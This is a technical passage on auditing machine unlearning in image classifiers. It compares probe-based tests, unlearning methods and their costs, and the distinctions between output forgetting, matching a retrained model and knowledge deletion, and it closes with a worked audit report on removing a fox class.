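The groups being compared determine what information the encoder loses. Comparing forget-set images with new images of the same class would remove traces of individual training images but could leave class information intact. Removing class information requires comparing forget-set images with retain-class images. If the forget features had exactly the same distribution as the pooled retain features, no classifier at that layer could tell them apart better than chance.

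Defeating one discriminator during training is a much weaker result. Suppose forget images are at (4, 1), retain images are at (1, 4), and the discriminator assigns any image whose first coordinate is above 2.5 to the forget class. If the encoder swapped the two groups, the discriminator would be wrong on every image and its loss would be very high. But the groups would be as far apart as before, and a new probe would separate them perfectly. The discriminator would then adapt, the encoder could swap the groups back, and this cycle may repeat.

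Real training is less extreme, but the discriminator still has to track features that keep changing, often with only a few updates at a time. An auditor's probe trains on frozen features for as long as needed. It may also use a different layer or draw a boundary that the discriminator could not represent.

Chance-level accuracy from the discriminator is not enough to show that the class is gone. The auditor should train several new probes, at least one of them larger than the discriminator, and compare their scores with those for retrained models. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024) uses adversarial learning for the related task of removing an annotated attribute from a model, and identifies evaluation as an area needing further research.

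### Choosing a method

The table compares the practical requirements. Retain accuracies are for test images, in percent.

| Method and task | Data needed | Cost | Retain accuracy | Retrained model's retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR with class-mean head, one CIFAR-10 class | Forget and retain sets | A few epochs, plus one pass over the data per epoch to recompute the head | 91.79 | 94.74 |
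| COLA, one CIFAR-10 class | Retain set | 5 minutes, against 155 for retraining | 95.36 | 95.64 |
| COLA, five ImageNet-1K classes | Retain set | 2.9 hours, against 44 for retraining | 76.15 | 75.88 |
| One-Point Contraction, three CIFAR-10 classes | Forget and retain sets | 17 minutes, against 59 for retraining | 93.14 | 91.70 |
| EC, 100 ImageNet-1K classes | Forget and retain sets | Training of auxiliary networks at three depths as well as the model | 73.84 | 77.62 |

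COLA is the only one of these methods that an operator can run after deleting the forget set, which helps when the law or a contract requires prompt deletion. All of them need retain data. An operator without retain data would have to use a method that needs only the forget set, such as ESC or POUR-D, and accept the weaknesses described earlier.

COLA is about 30 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 and 15 times faster on ImageNet-1K, while One-Point Contraction is only about 3.5 times faster than retraining. On a small dataset, retraining may be the better choice because it avoids doubts about what an approximate method has left behind.

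The choice of method depends partly on the goal. If the model should resemble one that never saw the class, COLA has the best published result for one class or a few, and EC has the best for 100 classes. If the model should lose all ability to recognise the class, scoring below the retrained model is an advantage, and UNSIR with a class-mean head has the strongest probe result among these methods. Either way, the particular model still needs to be tested, because COLA's score changed from near zero to 0.867 on a larger task.

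A good score is less convincing when the method was trained on that measure or a similar one. A class-mean head classifies images by almost the same rule as the nearest-mean test, so training against it directly lowers nearest-mean accuracy. UNSIR scores 9.29% on the nearest-mean test but 31.16% under a trained probe, and SCRUB scores 35.53% and 60.68%, so the trained probe is the fairer test. A discriminator's final accuracy is also part of the training process, and a low CKA with the original model is unsurprising for a method designed to move features away from it.

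Choosing settings by their test score can produce a similar bias even if the loss is unrelated to the test. Suppose an operator tries 20 equally good configurations whose forget probe accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 accuracies will on average be 5.6 points below the true mean. The operator should therefore tune on validation images, rerun the chosen configuration with new random seeds, and report a probe score on test images not used to make the choice.

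## What an audit result allows one to claim

Even with a retrained reference beside it, a forget probe accuracy does not tell an operator what to promise. The statement that a class is gone can express any of three goals:

- Output forgetting: the model no longer predicts the class.
- Matching retraining: the model is like one trained without the forget set.
- Knowledge deletion: the features do not help anyone recognise the class. The name comes from Lee and colleagues' work on ESC.

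### Evidence for each goal

A model that achieves either knowledge deletion or a match with retraining also achieves output forgetting. Retrained models never predict the missing class, so a model that matches them doesn't either. If no classifier can recognise the class from the features, the model's own head can't. Output forgetting doesn't imply either of the other goals, because a bias shift in the head can stop the model from predicting the class while leaving the encoder unchanged.

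The goal of matching a retrained model can conflict with the goal of deleting knowledge. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the retrained model had a forget probe accuracy of 77%, so it falls short of knowledge deletion. UNSIR with a class-mean head had an accuracy of 31%, which is closer to knowledge deletion but far from matching the retrained model.

| Goal | Evidence in favour | Result that refutes the claim |
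|---|---|---|
| Output forgetting | Forget accuracy near zero on held-out images | The model predicts the class for more than a stated share of its images |
| Matching retraining | Probes, layer-wise measures, feature similarity and relearning all within the range of several retrained models | Any one measure clearly outside that range, in either direction |
| Knowledge deletion | New classifiers of several kinds, at several layers, do no better than on an untrained network | Any one of them does clearly better |

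Output forgetting is the only goal an auditor can confirm directly. If the model labels none of n forget-class test images as that class, the 95% upper limit on r, the true rate at which it does so, solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. That is 0.3% for the 1,000 test images of a CIFAR-10 class and 3% for the 100 of a CIFAR-100 class. For the other two goals, a good result means only that the auditor's tests found nothing, so the report has to list those tests.

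A claim of knowledge deletion also needs a definition of "no help". Chance accuracy is too strict a standard, because a classifier can beat it even on the features of an untrained network, as Habbati and colleagues showed using prototypes.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two problems. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure.

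- Untraining S means producing a model that is indistinguishable, in distribution, from A(D ∖ S), a model trained on everything except S.
- Unlearning a concept means producing a model that is indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept in D. The algorithm receives only S, which may be a small part of S_full.

Untraining undoes the effect of the given examples, while unlearning also removes the concept they represent. Suppose an operator finds 500 of the 5,000 airplane images in a training set. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises airplanes, because it could have learned them from the other 4,500 images, while perfect unlearning leaves a model that resembles one never trained on any of the 5,000. Methods for one problem can fail at the other. As an example, Triantafillou and colleagues cite *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel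 et al., 2024), which deals with removing corrupted training data. Methods designed for untraining failed badly there when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

Untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. In class unlearning it usually does, since the forget set holds all images with the label. If the class is airplanes, the two differ when airplanes also appear in the background of beach photographs, or when the encoder started from weights pretrained on airplanes. An audit whose reference models start from the same pretrained weights tests whether the operator has untrained the fine-tuning data, but can't show that the model has unlearned airplanes.

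Neither definition requires knowledge deletion, because both compare the model with a retrained one, whose features may still separate airplanes from everything else. Triantafillou and colleagues treat concept erasure as a related but different aim. Erasure methods may guarantee only that a chosen kind of classifier, such as a linear one, can't detect the concept, and they don't have to produce a model that matches a retrained one.

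Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi gave "indistinguishable" a formal meaning in *Descent-to-Delete* (2021). For every set R of possible weights,

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in R) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. R can be the set of all weights for which a given probe scores above 80%, so a guarantee about the weights also limits every audit measure. If 5% of retrained models exceed 80%, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 at most 14.6% of unlearned models do. Methods such as SalUn and SCRUB come with no such guarantee for deep networks, so their users have to rely on audits.

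### How far forgetting should go

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, trace machine unlearning to the right to be forgotten in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They say the original goal is to remove the data's influence, so that the model is as if it had never seen the forget set, and that the retrained model provides a concrete baseline. By this standard, removing more than retraining would is over-forgetting. For example, an operator who removes the airplane class has no obvious reason to damage wing features that the network would have learned from birds anyway.

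Lee and colleagues classify unlearning requests by the requester's goal, which may be utility (stopping the model from using the knowledge) or privacy (preventing leaks). A model that can still use the knowledge fails a utility request, even if it matches a retrained model. Gao and colleagues reach a similar position by considering the features, and suggest that a method could do better than retraining by making features less transferable, with some loss of retain accuracy.

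Lee and colleagues also cite two objections to retraining as a standard. The first is that retrained models vary, which is a reason to use several as references but not a reason to favour deeper forgetting. The second is that different datasets can produce similar weights, so even a perfect match with a retrained model would not prove that the operator never used the data. This matters for proving what an operator did, but it does not affect an audit of features, which measures what is easy to decode from the present model.

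Much of the disagreement arises from differences in what people ask for. Someone who withdraws photographs from a dataset is asking for their effect to be removed, and retraining is the right standard for that. But a person may instead want the system not to recognise them, which is a larger request that a retrained model may not satisfy.

### Matching features as well as outputs

Recent evidence shows that matching retraining is harder than matching its predictions. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that agreement between outputs can break after one update. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model give identical scores on a set of images, and each takes one gradient step on its head using image i. Their scores for image j then differ by a vector of length

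η ‖g_i‖ · | h_r(x_i) · h_r(x_j) − h_u(x_i) · h_u(x_j) |

where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. In an earlier example, adding 100 to a feature that the head ignores left every score unchanged. If that feature was zero before, the inner product of two forget-set images rises by 100², or 10,000. With η = 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, a single step moves the two models' scores apart by 10.

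Retraining can also produce features that the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues construct data in which every input contains an easy shortcut to the label and a harder pattern. The pattern agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. These effects cancel, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pattern becomes useful, and a retrained network relies on it almost entirely. A network unlearned with Random Label does not switch to the pattern. If the forget set is a share ε of the data, the shortcut's strength relative to the pattern's approaches (1 − ε)/2ε, or about 50 for ε = 1%, while under retraining it approaches zero. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. The construction shows that this can happen when the forget set is a contradictory subgroup,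 but whole classes may behave differently.

Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight methods on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They removed 20 CIFAR-100 classes, one from each group of five related classes, and trained 20 models per method. From each model they took the main directions of variation in the features, and they grouped directions that respond alike to the same images. Their measure of missing features is

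D = √( Σ w_t² d_t² / Σ w_t² )

where w_t is the strength of feature t in the retrained models. The penalty d_t is 0 if the unlearned models have a close counterpart and 1 if they have nothing similar. If two features have strengths 3 and 4, the first has a counterpart and the second has a penalty of 0.5, D is 2/5, or 0.4.

The table gives percent accuracy on the retain and forget sets, followed by the results of a transfer test in which a new head learned to classify flower species from the frozen features. Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the forget set, and Representation Unlearning modifies the features directly.

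| Model | Retain set | Forget set | Features missing on flowers | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation Unlearning | 100.0 | 2.8 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| SalUn | 94.9 | 0.9 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 0.3 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| Random Label | 93.3 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

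Influence Unlearning did not make the network forget anything, but the network's features transfer almost as well as the retrained model's. Representation Unlearning came closest to retraining on the standard accuracies, but of all eight methods, its features for the forget set differed most from the retrained models'. Neither the accuracies nor the transfer test alone would have been enough to judge these methods.

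Fine-tuning never uses the forget set, yet it lowered accuracy on flowers by 10.7 points, so further training itself probably accounts for much of the loss. For most methods, the lowest learning rate that Dolgova and colleagues tried was twice that of the original training. In a separate experiment, adding the missing features back to SalUn's features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random ones did not. The absence of these features is therefore a likely cause of the poor transfer, whatever removed them.

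A large mismatch does not prove that class information remains. Dolgova and colleagues also trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Apart from the original model and Influence Unlearning, models with a larger mismatch had accuracy further from that of retrained models, but it was higher for some methods and lower for others. When they removed a single class from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, most methods instead left the features close to the original model's.

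### When residue matters

How much residual class information matters in practice depends on who can access the features. If the weights are released, anyone can replace the head or relearn the class, in some cases with only five labelled images.

A service that returns embeddings exposes the features even if it releases no weights. Its users don't need the head, so output forgetting gives no protection. They can average the embeddings of a few photographs of the forgotten class and search for similar images. The same applies when a company reuses an encoder for a new product, since the new head may learn to use information that the old one ignored.

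The stakes are higher when the class is one person's face. Face recognition systems often identify people outside their training data by comparing a photograph's features with a database of known people's features. A network retrained without someone's photographs may therefore still recognise them if their entry remains in the database. An operator who promises that a system will not recognise someone must delete that entry, however the network is changed. Lee and colleagues' published evidence on faces consists of heat maps for a network that classifies identities. After ESC, the highlighted regions move from the face to the background, but this does not test whether a new classifier could recognise the person.

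Residue matters less in a closed classifier that returns only labels. Outsiders can't train a probe on its features, and the forget label never appears. If the model labels every airplane "bird", its labels don't distinguish airplanes from birds. Returned probabilities reveal more, because airplanes may produce a different pattern of scores from birds. However, Cosma and Finke did not demonstrate an exploitable risk for a black-box classifier in their experiments on individual records. Residue matters more if the weights leak or the operator reuses the encoder.

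### Shown and supposed harms

Researchers have shown two harms. An attacker can restore a working classifier from a few images, and an outsider can find out which class an operator removed. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) describes an attack of the second kind, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on images of a candidate class. The model converges faster on classes it once trained on than on classes it never saw, so the attacker can identify the removed class from the speed of convergence. This attack is a relearning test, and the attacker needs images of the candidate class and the ability to train the model.

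Probe results do not show that training images can be recovered. Whoever trains a probe already has labelled examples of the class, and the probe returns only one label per image. High accuracy shows that the features separate the class, but not that they preserve the details of any photograph in the forget set. Lee and colleagues warn that malicious users could extract private information directly from the features, but probe accuracy does not demonstrate this. To claim that images can be reconstructed, an auditor needs a reconstruction attack that succeeds on the unlearned model and fails on retrained ones.

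Residual class information may also add little capability when the class is an ordinary one. Someone with labelled photographs of airplanes can train a classifier on any good public encoder. The unlearned model gives them an advantage only if its features work better or require fewer examples than the alternatives.

A probe also can't show whether a particular photograph was in the training data. That requires a membership test, which compares forget-set images with new images of the same class, and this test needs a control too. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the membership attack succeeded 49.23% of the time on the original model and 63.17% on the retrained one, which had not trained on the forget-set images. Its success rate in that experiment therefore does not measure leakage from the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues add that a membership attack can fail on every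 forget-set image while the model retains the concept.

### Harms of over-forgetting

Removing too much information about a class can reveal which class the operator removed. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) points out that a retrained model's predictions for the forget class lean towards similar classes. For example, a network retrained without cats might assign a cat photograph a 60% probability of being a dog. An unlearned model that gives every remaining class the same probability differs noticeably from a retrained one. An outsider could submit images of many candidate classes and look for unusually even scores.

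The attack in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this kind of clue. It examines the probability the model gives the class nearest the forget class, and it exposed weaknesses in existing methods. The proposed remedy starts with the same target probabilities as head distillation and shifts them towards similar classes. If this works, the outputs look more like a retrained model's, but an auditor would still have to examine the features.

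Over-forgetting can also harm classes that resemble the removed one. When POUR removed dogs or cats, for example, performance on other animals dropped. Some such damage comes from the loss of training data rather than from the unlearning method. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence for the change in a model's chance of labelling one example correctly when another example is added to the training data. If photographs of foxes help a network recognise wolves, even a model retrained without them may lose some accuracy on wolves. Accuracy on wolves may instead rise, because the network can no longer mislabel them as foxes.

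The fair measure of harm is the difference in accuracy between the retrained and unlearned models on each retain class. Suppose accuracy on wolves is 94% in the original model, 92% in the retrained one and 86% in the unlearned one. The unlearned model loses eight points, but retraining also loses two, so the unlearning method is responsible for six. With 19 retain classes, an eight-point loss on one class lowers average retain accuracy by only 0.4 points, so it would be easy to miss in the average.

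### A worked audit report

In this invented example, a ResNet-18 classifies photographs of 20 animal species. The operator trained it from random weights and then used an approximate method to make it unlearn the fox class. The auditor has 500 held-out photographs per species and trains ten reference models with the original recipe, leaving out only the fox photographs. The head-only baseline is the original model with a lower bias on the fox output.

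The auditor fixes the following tests in advance:

1. Measure output accuracy on held-out images.
2. Train an all-class linear probe on half of the held-out images, score it on the other half, and swap the halves.
3. At each of the last three blocks, estimate how much usable information the features hold about whether an image shows a fox. The reader trains on one half of the held-out images and the auditor computes its log loss on the other.
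4. Reset the fox row of each head, then fine-tune each model on five fox images mixed with retain images. Count the epochs until fox accuracy reaches 80% with retain accuracy above 85%, up to a limit of 50. Repeat with five different sets of fox images and take the median.

| Test | Original | Head-only baseline | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output forget accuracy | 93.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
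| Output retain accuracy | 92.4% | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Forget probe accuracy | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.0% | 71.0% on average, standard deviation 2.5 |
| Probe's false positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Usable information above the retrained average, blocks 2, 3 and 4 (nats) | 0.01, 0.07, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.20 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.12 | 0 by definition |
| Median epochs to relearn foxes | 4 | 4 | 12 | 27 in the fastest model; four never succeeded |

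The output accuracies support a claim of output forgetting. None of the 500 fox images was labelled correctly, which puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 0.6%. These accuracies are not evidence about the features, because the head-only baseline, which leaves the features unchanged, does equally well.

The probe's excess is 13 points. With ten references, the 95% prediction interval for another retrained model is 71.0 ± 5.9%, and the unlearned model is well above it. The probe also has a lower false positive rate on the unlearned model, so the excess can't be explained by the probe simply labeling more images as foxes. The unlearned model scores nine points below the baseline, so the method did change the encoder.

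The layer-wise gaps are largest at the last block. They add up to 0.15 nats, compared with 0.28 for the original model, which gives an index of 0.54. The auditor should not claim that 54% of the model's knowledge of foxes remains, because the index depends on the reader and the choice of blocks.

In the relearning test, the unlearned model was faster than all ten references. This is consistent with the probe result but is weak evidence by itself, because if the unlearned model were no different from another retrained model, it would still be the fastest 1 time in 11 by chance. The five image sets all test the same unlearned model, so they do not provide five independent results.

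The reference models differ from the original model only in having been trained without the fox photographs, so the auditor can attribute the excess to training on the forget set. Some of it could have arisen during unlearning, if the method used those photographs and made foxes distinguishable in a new way. The results do not show that anyone can reconstruct a photograph or identify which ones the operator used.

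Had every measure fallen within the range of the references, the auditor could have written only that these tests did not distinguish the model from ten retrained ones. The report would also have had to state that a linear classifier recognises 71% of foxes from the retrained models' features, or readers might have mistaken the result for knowledge deletion. The actual results support this sentence:

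"The model no longer labels held-out fox photographs as foxes, but foxes are easier to recognise from its features than from those of ten models trained in the same way without the fox photographs. A new linear classifier identified 84% of held-out foxes from the unlearned model's features, compared with an average of 71% from the retrained models'."
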